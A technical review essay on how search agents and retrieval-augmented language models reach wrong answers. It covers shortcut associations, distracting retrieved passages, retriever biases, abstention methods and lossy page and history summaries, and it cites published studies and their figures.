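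The models' internals show a similar sequence. Language models process text in layers, and researchers can read off the word a model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. In one example, Llama-3's top word was "languages" in the middle layers, then "English", and became "Japanese" only at the end. The statement and the question fed into the answer along separate routes, which competed mainly between layers 17 and 24. Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 cases in which the statement had determined the answer and blocked its influence at layers 17 and 24. In 465 of them, the model switched to an answer that fitted the question alone. The blocked route was therefore a cause of many errors, though more than half of the answers did not switch.

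The same pattern would turn "Dutch" into "Amsterdam". The answer to the question about the Veldmaat Institute should be a city, the page contains a word that suggests the Netherlands, and Amsterdam is the city most readily associated with the Netherlands. This example is an illustration, not a result from the paper. Cheng and colleagues used unrelated statements, whereas the pages a search agent retrieves are usually about the right subject, which probably makes their cues harder to ignore.

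Some of the paper's examples resemble the capital-city error. Pythia 12B, an open research model, first gave "Compton" as the place where the music producers Cool & Dre had started out, but changed its answer to "Paris" after a statement that some other work was in French. After a statement that a certain man worked for the BBC, Llama-3 70B gave "London" as the place where Rudolf Lothar died. These are single examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the substituted answer was a capital. The models also lacked the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Size made little difference, since unrelated statements determined the top answer about as often in Llama-3 70B as in the 8B version.

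### Facts that a model can state but does not use

Comparisons between numbers are a cleaner test of whether a model uses facts it can recall, because the researcher can ask for the numbers directly. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions like "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and separately asked for the length of each river. The models would have scored substantially higher if they had compared the numbers they gave.

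Lehmann and colleagues built a set of questions to find out what the models were doing instead, with each possible cue pointing to the right answer exactly half the time. The order of the two names mattered most. The smallest Qwen3 model they tested was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item came in the position it favoured. Models were also roughly 10–25% more likely to be right when the larger item was the more popular one, and about 5–15% more likely when its name was more closely associated with words like "longest". For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these three cues predicted the models' answers better than their own numbers did.

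The largest models, with 32 billion parameters, tended to rely on their numbers when those numbers were accurate and to fall back on surface cues when they were not. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed no such pattern. Letting the Qwen3 models reason in writing raised their accuracy by 5–9 percentage points but left many contradictions. In many of the written traces, the model seemed to have settled on an answer first and then produced numbers to justify it. An agent's written reasoning about why an institute must be in Amsterdam may be equally poor evidence of how it reached that answer.

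Recall also depends on how a question introduces its subject. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared direct questions with short scenarios that need the same fact. A direct question might ask for Germany's capital, while in the scenario a traveller arrives in Germany and heads to the country's political capital, which the model has to name. The team tested nine models with up to 12 billion parameters on 1,742 facts in five languages. Scenarios generally lowered accuracy, which fell most on questions about capitals, headquarters and native languages.

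In English, Gemma-3-12B named 92.6% of capitals correctly when asked directly and 80.4% in the scenarios. In the scenarios, it missed 43 capitals that it had named when asked directly. Larger Llama models lost less accuracy, with the 8B version falling only from 92.0% to 89.9%, but the largest Gemma model missed more known capitals than the smallest. For headquarters, the smallest Llama model fell from 76.5% to 64.7% and the 8B version didn't fall at all, although there were only 51 such facts. Some of the losses may be due to the scoring, which accepted a reply only if it began with the right answer.

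In these questions the capital is the correct answer, so the study doesn't measure how often a capital replaces another city. It is relevant to search agents because a model may know where an organisation has its headquarters but fail to recall it when the organisation is mentioned in the middle of other text, as on a web page.

### What newer models change

In 2024, studies usually found that strong associations misled even the best models. In *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced EUREQA, a test in which a model has to identify an unnamed entity by following a chain of relations to other entities. They designed the chains so that words in the prompt suggested a wrong answer. GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions correctly.

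Models have since become much better at chaining facts, even without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* is a post that tests models on its own set of questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model must reply immediately with only the answer. The post reports that GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of the three-step questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

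The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that included the numbers from 1 to 300 as meaningless filler, which appears to give a model more room to compute. Without the filler, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The author couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning in the normal way and estimates a slightly under 10% chance that this seriously inflated its scores.

Even these results show a wide gap between knowing facts and combining them. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge was not the main obstacle. As *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, earlier studies of models' internals found that a model can retrieve the linking fact correctly and then fail to use it in later layers.

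A model's ability to combine facts seems to depend heavily on its training data. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that models could recall 97% of single facts about people and still fail to combine them. Adding training texts that combined facts helped with new questions about the people in those texts, but never with questions about anyone else. If the same holds for organisations, a small institute that few texts mention would be among the hardest cases.

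Smaller models can do poorly even when the prompt contains the facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models were given three people's birth years, along with a statement that three others were born in the same years, and had to answer when one of those others was born. Most scored near the 33% expected from guessing, and only the largest standard models, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%.

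These limits matter less for search agents than for models that must answer immediately, because agents usually reason in writing. The TrapQA scores with profiles suggest that an agent given both the Utrecht address and the word "Dutch" now has a good chance of using the address.

Being better at combining facts doesn't remove the shortcut, however, because getting from "Dutch" to "Amsterdam" also means combining facts, which such a model can do more easily too. The model may not need the intermediate step, since *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether models work through such chains or store the combined link directly.

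Better reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. If the training text didn't mention the Veldmaat Institute, the model has no correct location to weigh against "Utrecht", and the agent can avoid the error only by recognising that it doesn't know. The model's confidence may be a poor guide to this. In TrapQA, DeepSeek without reasoning gave its right and wrong answers the same average confidence, about 85 out of 100, although Claude with high thinking was less confident in its wrong answers (74) than in its right ones (88). Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were more confident in wrong answers when the entities often appeared together on Wikipedia. An agent that searches further only when its confidence is low may therefore never look for the institute's address.

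## How retrieved passages about a related fact mislead the model

A model that never learned where the Veldmaat Institute is can still name the right city if its search finds the address. But the search may return only pages about the institute that don't give its location. These are distracting passages if they make the model more likely to give a wrong answer. They can do more harm than an empty result, because a model that retrieves nothing is often more likely to answer "I don't know".

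### Why search returns neighbouring facts

Many systems find passages by dense retrieval. A language model turns the question into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for every passage in the collection. The system then compares the vectors, often by taking their dot product:

score(q, p) = E(q) · E(p)

Here q is the question, p is a passage, and E(q) and E(p) are their vectors. The passages with the highest scores come first.

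The score reflects how similar a passage is to the question, and a very similar passage may still not answer it. "The Veldmaat Institute is a Dutch institute for soil research" is about the right institute and differs from the question only in which fact it gives, so it will probably score well. A long staff page with the Utrecht address in its last line may score worse, because a single vector represents the whole page and the address is a small part of it.

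Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured how much the presence of an answer affects the score a retriever gives a document. Each test used 250 questions, one of which asks for the sister city of Leonessa, an Italian town. They compared a document that opens by naming the sister city, Gonesse, with a copy that opens with Leonessa's province and region instead. The best retrievers scored documents with the answer higher on average, but one retriever, trained without labelled examples, tended to score them lower. Other features often had a larger effect. Retrievers gave higher scores to short documents, to documents that used exactly the same form of a name as the question, and to documents with the relevant sentence at the beginning. A long page with an address at the bottom is therefore at a disadvantage because of both its length and the address's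 position.

In the hardest test by Fayyaz and colleagues, eight retrievers compared a short document that repeated the subject's name but lacked the answer with a longer one that contained the answer. They ranked the longer document first in only 0.4% to 8% of pairs. Real pages are seldom so unfavourable, as the test surrounded the answer with eight sentences from an unrelated article, which makes it close to a worst case. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) reports a milder form of the problem in searches for tables. Retrievers reliably found the right group of similar tables, but they were often little better than chance at picking the one in that group with the answer.

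A retriever can also favour passages that contain the expected answer. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) queried eight retrievers for the citizenship of Mukul Roy, who is Indian, and gave them two sentences to rank. "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" has the right relation but an unexpected answer, while "Mukul Roy died in India" has the expected answer but the wrong relation. A retriever that ranked by relation would always put the Bulgaria sentence first. Across 1,000 such pairs, the largest retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, put the sentence with the wrong relation first 65% of the time, and the others did so between 37% and 57% of the time.

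To measure how strongly each retriever expected an answer, Avigad and colleagues used the word predictions of the language model on which its developers had built it:

x = log P(expected answer) − log P(alternative answer)

Qwen3-Embedding-8B chose the wrong relation 75% of the time in the half of the pairs with the larger values of x, compared with 55% in the other half. Its overall rate was 88% for questions about headquarters, where the competing sentence stated that the organisation "was created in" or "used to work in" the expected city. Rates for headquarters ranged from 14% to 95% across the six retrievers with enough examples, so a high rate isn't a fixed property of dense retrieval.

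These rates apply only to pairs in which the underlying model already favoured the expected answer. That answer was also the true one, so the bias would often have helped a user. It would do harm where the model favours a false answer. For example, if a retriever associates Dutch institutes with Amsterdam, it might rank a sentence about a conference the Veldmaat Institute once held in Amsterdam above the sentence that gives the institute's Utrecht address.

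All three studies used retrievers that researchers can run themselves. Web search engines combine dense retrieval with many other signals, and their full ranking methods aren't public, so the results apply most directly to agents that search a company's or library's own documents.

### Why the model accepts the passage

A poor search result matters only if the model uses it. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave seven open models a question and a single passage that did not answer it. The prompt told the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacked the answer. They defined the distracting effect of a passage p for a question q as

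DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

For example, if the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.3, the distracting effect is 0.7. The measure counts any failure to abstain, including when the model answers from memory against instructions, so Amiraz and colleagues use it mainly to compare passages for the same question.

They took some passages from search results and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others, of four types:

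| Type | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | A fact close to the one asked for | For Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, that of his eldest son |
| Hypothetical | A different answer under different circumstances | For a traditional fifth-anniversary gift, a hunting trip in ancient Rome |
| Negation | A wrong answer that the passage rejects | A "common misconception" about whether students pay tax |
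| Modal statement | A wrong answer marked as uncertain | A way in which the Egyptians "may" have built the pyramids |

The related-topic passages were the least distracting of the four, and the modal statements were the most. Passages from ordinary search were more distracting still, and many of them also contained a related fact, so the low ranking of the related-topic passages doesn't show that related facts are fairly harmless. One question was when the Japanese cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the answer is April 2005. A search result mentioned that episodes with a new English soundtrack had aired on the same channel from 29 September 2007. This passage had the maximum distracting effect, 1.0, for all seven models. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, answered with the 2007 date even when the prompt also contained the correct passage.

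The passage about Lincoln's son gives a different person's date of birth and names that person. The *One Piece* passage has the right programme, channel and kind of event, and is wrong only because those broadcasts were not the first. A model can easily miss such a small difference. In another example, Qwen-2.5-7B dated the first airbag in a car to 1987 because a passage described a Porsche from that year as the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard.

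Passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each passage together and reorders the results, made the irrelevant passages in the top five more distracting still. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that a passage good enough to fool the search system is also likely to fool the model that answers. In support of this, passages became less distracting when the team searched for text close to the question but far from its answer, by subtracting the answer's vector from the question's:

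E′(q, a) = E(q) − E(a)

Better search therefore finds the answer more often, but when it fails, it is harder to tell that the passages it returns don't contain the answer.

Having the correct passage only partly protected the models from distracting ones. When they saw only the correct passage, the seven models correctly answered between 79% and 84% of questions that people had typed into Google. Adding one passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered their accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 percentage points, while adding one below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, lost the least accuracy from the strongly distracting passages, but its accuracy still fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

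In the *One Piece* and airbag examples, the wrong answer was in the passage. A page that contains only the word "Dutch" has no city for the model to copy, so it may be less distracting. Amiraz and colleagues don't report separate figures for passages of this kind.

They also tried to make two Llama models more robust by training them on 800 questions with highly distracting passages. In half of the examples, none of the passages contained the answer, but the model still had to give it. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.0% of the Google questions correctly when no passage contained the answer, up from 12.8%. Such training helps a model ignore poor passages and rely on its memory. It could make the model do worse on the Veldmaat question, where it has no correct city to remember and should abstain.

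### From unrelated to closely related passages

In an earlier study, *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) examined more systematically how the error grows as a passage becomes more closely related to the question. They first recorded each model's answer from memory. They then showed the model a passage and offered it three choices: its earlier answer, a wrong answer suggested by the passage, and "I'm not sure".

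One question asked where the basketball player Julius Erving was born. The correct answer was New York City, and the wrong answer offered was Baltimore. An unrelated passage described another man's homes in and near Baltimore. A partially related one combined a paragraph about Erving with a general introduction to Baltimore. For the related passages, GPT-4 Turbo invented connections between Erving and Baltimore, such as a memorable game he had played there. The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong answer.

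| Model | Unrelated | Partially related | Related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3% | 5.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 72.2% | 85.1% | 83.5% |

For the three stronger models, most of the increase in errors came with the related passages. Passages that mentioned Erving and Baltimore separately had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, but passages that connected the two roughly doubled the error rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo also chose "I'm not sure" less often with related passages (28% of cases) than with unrelated ones (72%).

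These results conflict less with the low distracting effect of the Lincoln passage than they seem to. Wu and colleagues' related passages linked the right person to a wrong city, whereas the Lincoln passage gave a date for the wrong person. How much a passage misleads the model may depend more on how directly it connects the question's subject with a possible answer than on how similar its topic is.

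GPT-3.5 Turbo's error rate rose from 22.5% with one related passage to 27.4% with three. The rate fell to 5.5% when Wu and colleagues added a passage supporting the model's original answer, and to 2.7% when the model could also reply in its own words instead of choosing from a list. Telling the model to think step by step increased its errors, apparently because it reasoned from the irrelevant details to a wrong conclusion. Telling it to ignore irrelevant information helped only slightly.

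All of these models are long out of date, but true statements have misled newer ones too. For *TruthTrap* (2026), Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues wrote questions about Iran in English and Farsi and paired each with a hint that was true but pointed towards a wrong answer. The hints lowered the accuracy of nine models by 25% on average, and the models chose the hinted option up to 77% of the time. The models often misjudged the hints when asked about them separately, but still used them in their answers. Shafiei and colleagues chose the hints to be persuasive, so ordinary web pages would probably mislead the same models less often.

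### Answering without sufficient evidence

In many of these tests, the model had a correct answer available, either in another passage or in its memory. An agent that finds only the word "Dutch" has neither. Joren and colleagues studied this situation more directly by separating questions with sufficient evidence from those without it. They define a question and its retrieved text as having "sufficient context" if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. Applying this label doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can use it while running.

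A language model can assign the label. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human annotators on 93% of 115 difficult examples. A check for the words of the correct answer in the text agreed with them 81% of the time, but a live system cannot use this check because it doesn't know the correct answer. The 7% of cases that Gemini got wrong could still matter here, because near misses are the evidence a judge is most likely to mistake for an answer.

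Joren and colleagues then tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 2 on three sets of questions. Retrieved text improved accuracy overall but made the models abstain less often. Claude abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 19%. GPT-4o's rate changed little, from 34% to 31%.

When the evidence was insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several steps, although Claude abstained more than the others. The leading models still answered correctly in 35–62% of these cases. The other 38–65% were wrong answers or abstentions, so wherever wrong answers outnumbered abstentions, at least 19% of replies were wrong.

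Joren and colleagues think most of the correct answers came from facts already in the models' memory. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or cases in which the text supplied one step and the model's memory supplied the next. A model that reads "Dutch" and answers "Amsterdam" combines text and memory in the same way.

A rule that made the system abstain whenever the evidence was insufficient would also remove all of these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to estimate the probability that an answer is wrong:

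P(wrong) = σ(b + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × sufficiency)

Sufficiency is 1 or 0. The numbers b, w₁ and w₂ are learned from past answers, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The system abstains if this probability is above a threshold, which an operator can set lower for medical questions than for casual ones.

Such a system is scored on coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy, which is the share of those answers that are correct. In the earlier example of 100 organisations, the agent that searches and then guesses the capital has 100% coverage and 80% selective accuracy. The agent that searches and then says it doesn't know has 50% coverage and 100% selective accuracy.

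Adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by 2–10% over confidence alone in the settings where it helped. The largest gains were for Gemma on one set of questions at the strictest thresholds, but the label added nothing for Gemma on another set. The method might help with the Veldmaat question, because "Amsterdam" could be a confident answer with a sufficiency label of 0. Training models to reply "I don't know" was less successful, as they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

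Newer models have replaced every model in these tests, so the rates of wrong answers are a poor guide to current systems. But the label and the method don't depend on any particular model.

### Testing a draft answer with a second search

An agent can also respond to weak evidence by searching again. In CounterRefine, Huang and Deng's system, the model drafts an answer from an initial search and then looks for evidence about that draft. It searches with the original question again and with the question plus the draft answer. For questions about people, places, dates and numbers, it also searches for the draft answer alone. The model then decides whether to keep the draft or replace it, and fixed rules block replacements that have the wrong form or too little connection to the cited text.

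On 4,326 short factual questions, the second stage raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% for GPT-5. Claude changed only 5.6% of its drafts. These changes corrected 180 wrong answers and made 8 correct answers wrong.

Some of the repairs made an answer more precise. When asked what year the Pakistani politician Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry joined the Muslim League, the system first answered "1940s". The second search found the exact year, 1942. The same process could turn "the Netherlands" into "Utrecht" if the search can find a page with the address.

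In most of the harmful changes, the system mistook a nearby relation, event or date for the one asked about. In one case, it correctly drafted 1920 as the year the Colombian municipality of Arboletes was founded, but then found text about its formal establishment as a municipality and changed the answer to August 1958. Another question asked who had appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India. The draft correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, but the second search found text about the government behind the appointment, and the system changed the answer to the prime minister, Indira Gandhi.

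The fixed rules can't catch these errors because they check only that words or numbers from the new answer appear in the cited text. A sentence about the institute's Amsterdam conference would pass. Searching for "Veldmaat Institute Amsterdam" could make such a sentence easier to find, but this risk seems small compared with the benefit, since there were only 8 harmful changes among 4,326 questions.

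It is less clear that the improvement comes from adding the draft answer to the query. With both models, a second pass using only the original question scored exactly the same as the full system on 300 questions from a different test. But those questions came with a fixed set of passages, so the result may not apply to open web searches.

Another check could compare the relation in the answer with a database. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints*, Hashemifar, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026) extract subject–relation–object triples from an answer and look for conflicts with stored facts. They argue that this can expose answers that name the right entities but connect them wrongly, which a general test of whether the text supports the answer may miss. Their full system, which chooses a repair for each type of error, did better than a single search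 but no better than retrieving more passages. On a fact-checking test, two versions of the system scored 60.8% and 61.5%, while retrieving more passages scored 61.8%. The database would also need an entry for the Veldmaat Institute, and if it had one, the agent could have looked up the city there.

### Current models and the right page

The best current models handle surrounding information much better when the text they are given includes the answer. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about real PDF documents, such as company reports, research papers and manuals. In one condition the models saw only the pages that annotators had marked as needed for the answer, and in another they saw the three pages that a search system ranked highest within the document. Because the extra pages came from the same document, many of them probably contained neighbouring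 facts.

The comparison covers questions about tables and complex layouts. The figures below show how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when given retrieved pages that included every page it needed.

| Model | Loss with all the right pages retrieved |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 1.9–4.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9 points |

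The two Gemini models are much older than the other three. In 87% of the Gemini models' errors with all the right pages present, they cited a correct page but took the wrong value from it. The wrong value may often have been a neighbouring fact, such as the figure for another year in the same table, but Sourati and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

The Gemini models received pages from a different search system, so the comparison is not perfectly even. That difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since each model had all the pages it needed. The loss disappeared on charts that filled a single-page document, where both conditions supplied the same page, which supports the explanation that the additional pages interfered with the older models' reading.

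Even the newest models made many errors when given only the right pages. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 81.7% over the whole test, and all the models found tables in financial reports especially hard. The best models now make only a small share of their errors because other pages distract them, and a larger share because they have trouble reading the right page.

When the search missed at least one necessary page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost 35–39 points. This condition is closest to the Veldmaat question, but we can't tell whether the models guessed or abstained, because the scoring had no separate category for abstentions. The models also saw images of whole pages, whereas a search agent may receive only another model's summary.

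## What summaries drop and add between the page and the answer

Search agents commonly use page summaries, which condense one web page, and history summaries, which condense everything the agent has done so far. Both save space, and agents that use them often answer more questions correctly than agents that don't. But a summary can leave out the line the agent needed, or turn a vague statement into a definite one.

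### How the two summaries work

*Search More, Think Less*, by Chen and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO (2026), includes the full prompt its agent uses to summarize pages. The agent's page-reading tool resembles the visit tool that Zhu and colleagues describe. The second model, here DeepSeek-V3.2, returns three pieces of text.

| | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| In | Address | The page's web address |
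| In | Content | The text of the page |
| In | Goal | What the agent wants to find out |
| Out | Rationale | Why the extracted content is relevant to the goal |
| Out | Evidence | Passages from the page, copied or lightly edited |
| Out | Summary | A short account based on the evidence |

The prompt tells the summariser to ignore tangential content, to keep the original wording as far as possible and not to omit important details.

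The summariser receives a goal written by the agent, not the user's question. If the goal is "find where the Veldmaat Institute is located", the input doesn't show that the user wants a city, so a sentence that names the country would seem to meet the goal. The output also has no field for what the page lacks. A summariser that finds no address can still say so in the summary, but the prompt doesn't require it, and the rationale field is worded as if the page contained something relevant.

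A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, so agents summarize their history. The agent in *Search More, Think Less* has room for about 128,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Every five steps it updates a written plan, which contains the status of each subtask (completed, in progress or blocked) and a review of the approaches tried so far. When the context fills up, the agent updates the plan once more and deletes everything before it. For the pages it has already read, it then has only the information about them that is in the plan. Other agents have a model summarize the whole history instead, with much the same effect.

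### From "registered in" to "Amsterdam"

The following trace is invented, but each rewording in it is small and plausible. The agent has opened a page about the Veldmaat Institute that doesn't give its office address.

| Stage | Text | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Page | "The institute is a foundation registered in the Netherlands." | |
| Page summary | "The institute appears to be based in the Netherlands. No office address found." | The relation: "registered in" is now "based in" |
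| History summary | "Location: Netherlands" | The hedge and the note about the address are gone |
| Answer | "Amsterdam" | The model has added a city from memory |

An organisation can be registered in one country and have its office in another, so "based in" is already an inference. The word "appears" marks it as one, but the history summary drops that word, along with the only sentence that gave the agent a reason to keep looking. The remaining text looks complete, and it gives the model that writes the answer no indication that a search for an address failed.

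A summary could drop the city in the same way if the page did contain it. Suppose the page mentioned Utrecht only in a staff member's entry, which gave the days she works "at our Utrecht office". A summariser looking for the institute's location might well omit the list of working days as tangential, and Utrecht with it.

A real trajectory in *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how useful a note about missing information can be. In the paper's agent, one language model alternates between two roles. The planner sees only the question and the current summary, and either writes search queries or answers. The synthesizer reads the search results and rewrites the summary. In this trajectory, the summary includes a list of gaps.

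The question in that example describes an African author and asks which years he worked as a probation officer. The first round of searches identified the Kenyan writer Ken Walibora and confirmed that he had been a probation officer. The summary listed the years as not yet found and added a guess, marked as unconfirmed, that he did this work in the 1990s or early 2000s. The planner searched again and found the dates 1988–96 on his LinkedIn profile. If the summary had not marked the guess as unconfirmed, the planner might have answered with the wrong years.

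Two other clues were that the author had wanted to be a police officer as a child and that one of his books became compulsory school reading in 2017. Both summaries listed these as unconfirmed, but the final answer presented them as matching. Its only support for the first was that probation work is close to policing. For the second, it gave no year or source, only the claim that Walibora's works had entered African school curricula. The answer to the question was correct, but a user reading it would not learn that these two clues were unconfirmed.

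### When the summary is all the agent has

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied agents' tendency to imitate their own earlier replies, but they also measured what happens when a summary replaces the history. In one test, they started an agent in a maze with a record of four pointless steps (right, left, right, left). An agent that always saw its last six turns reached the goal in only 2 of 64 attempts. When they periodically cut the history back to the latest turn, the agent reached it in 21.

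They then tried several ways of clearing the history on BrowseComp, a set of questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. They ran each setting twice on 128 questions, for a total of 256 runs per setting. All settings shared the same first 12 steps. The agent was Tongyi DeepResearch, and the summariser was a general model of similar size, so that a stronger model would not do the agent's reasoning for it.

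| What the agent kept when its history was cleared | Answered early | Early answers correct | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3% | 56.0% | 25.0% |
| A summary | 63.7% | 37.4% | 27.7% |
| The last six turns | 30.9% | 61.0% | 29.3% |
| A summary and the last six turns | 30.8% | 63.3% | 28.1% |

The fall from 56.0% to 37.4% applies only to early answers, which are those the agent gave before it ran out of steps. It compares an agent that kept a summary with one that kept nothing, not with one that kept its full history. Over all runs, the agent with a summary got slightly more questions right, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

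The number of runs with an early answer rose from 75 to 163. Correct early answers rose from 42 to 61 and wrong ones from 33 to 102. Some fall in accuracy was to be expected, since an agent that remembers its earlier work will attempt harder questions than one that keeps forgetting it, but 69 of the 88 additional early answers were wrong.

How much this matters depends on what a system does when it runs out of steps. In the experiment, the agent then had to guess, and only about 11–15% of these guesses were correct in each of the four settings. A system that reported failure instead would have given 33 wrong answers without the summary and 102 with it.

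Wan and colleagues suggest that errors in the summaries misled the agent. They didn't test this directly, and agents also stop early for other reasons. But the last row of the table fits their explanation, because the extra early answers disappeared when the agent could see its six most recent turns as well as the summary. In the Veldmaat case, those turns might include a page summary with the words "No office address found".

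### Certainty that the evidence lacked

Wan and colleagues examined the summaries from 15 cases in which the agent had failed. In 10 cases, the summary stated uncertain things as definite, and in 9 it made overly absolute claims. In 7 cases, it omitted searches that had led nowhere, which an agent may then repeat, and in 7 it omitted important findings. Many summaries had more than one of these faults.

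One question was about a short-lived 1990s television series and the backgrounds of three of its actors. The summary opened with *Savannah* as the series that matched the criteria, but later included the caveat that nothing confirmed one of the actors as a Caribbean immigrant. An agent that relied only on the opening sentence would have accepted *Savannah* without knowing that one condition was unconfirmed.

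In another case, the agent was looking for the city associated with an author who had published a short story in September 2023. Its search queries repeatedly included "Bath UK author". The websites contained nothing verifiable, so the only support for Bath was that the agent had kept searching for it. The summary acknowledged the lack of verifiable information but still concluded that the repeated mention of Bath "indicates that Bath is the city associated with the author".

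The same could happen to an agent that suspects Amsterdam and searches for "Veldmaat Institute Amsterdam" several times. Huang and Deng's CounterRefine deliberately searches for its own draft answers, which usually helps. A system that does this and also summarises its history needs to keep its queries separate from its findings.

Fifteen cases from one summariser are too few to give reliable percentages. The agent failed in all 15, so it is unclear whether overconfident wording was less common when it succeeded. The review shows that these errors occur, but not how often they cause a wrong answer.

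### Missing links and missing names

Summaries can also mislead an agent even when every statement in them is true. When Wu and colleagues inspected wrong answers on GAIA, a test for general assistants, they found summaries that described two entities correctly but omitted the relationship between them. The planner then drew the wrong conclusion, even though the agent had retrieved all the facts it needed.

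For example, one page might state that a foundation funds the Veldmaat Institute, and another that the foundation's office is in Amsterdam. A summary might reduce this to "Veldmaat Institute: soil research. Partner foundation: Amsterdam office." From this, the planner cannot determine whether the foundation funds the institute, owns it or shares its building. Amsterdam would be the right answer for the institute's location only if the two shared a building.

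Wu and colleagues found a different pattern on BrowseComp. When search results conflicted, the synthesizer sometimes put a wrong claim from an authoritative-looking source into the summary, and in later rounds the agent tended to look for support for it. They don't report how common either pattern was.

In *RECON*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to summarise the results of each search before the agent reads them. One of the researchers checked 100 summaries for questions that people had typed into Google. Fourteen had lost information in a way that could prevent a correct answer, because they dropped names, dates or numbers, or altered compound phrases. A name such as "Utrecht" could be lost in this way. The count depends on one person's judgement, and the agent can sometimes recover the information by searching again.

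The style of summary may also matter. Xu and colleagues trained their summariser on examples in six styles but used only the one called "clarity", mainly because it was the shortest. Its instructions are to use simple, direct language and unambiguous statements, which could encourage a model to drop a word like "appears". The "factual correctness" style, which excludes anything inferred or assumed, might have kept more of the hedges in almost the same space, since its examples averaged 593 characters against 581 for "clarity". Xu and colleagues didn't test that style with the agent.

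### Why agents use summaries anyway

Despite these losses, the agents in *RECON* answered more questions correctly with summaries than without. Average accuracy over seven tests rose from 30.3% to 34.7% for an agent with 3 billion parameters, and from 43.1% to 44.4% for one with 7 billion. The comparison somewhat favours the summaries, because the shorter text left room for five passages per search instead of three and for up to five searches instead of three.

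One likely reason for the improvement is that a good summary removes distracting passages. For a question about how many episodes were in the second series of *The A Word*, the search also returned a passage about the second season of *The L Word*. The summary left that programme out and cut the text from 1,821 characters to 339. But a poor summariser can make the agent less accurate than it would be with the original passages. When Xu and colleagues skipped the training stage that taught the summariser to recognise relevant passages, the larger agent's accuracy fell to 30.4%, below the 43.1% it achieved without summaries.

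The advantage of working from a summary can be larger on long searches. Wu and colleagues trained two agents on the same questions, one that kept a growing record of everything and one that worked from a summary. Before any reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward), the first averaged 32.6% over five tests and the second averaged 44.1%. The agents also differed in other ways, including that only the second separated planning from reading. In a separate test with room for 64,000 tokens, two strong models that kept everything ran out of space before answering about six in ten BrowseComp questions.

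Some of the benefit may come from clearing the history rather than from the summary. Wan and colleagues tested three models on eight other tasks, including mazes, word games and online shopping. Summaries did better than always keeping the last six turns for two of the models, but periodically clearing the history without a summary did at least slightly better than summarising for all three. Most of these tasks don't depend on remembering a fact from a page, so the result may not carry over to search.

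### How readily agents accept a summary

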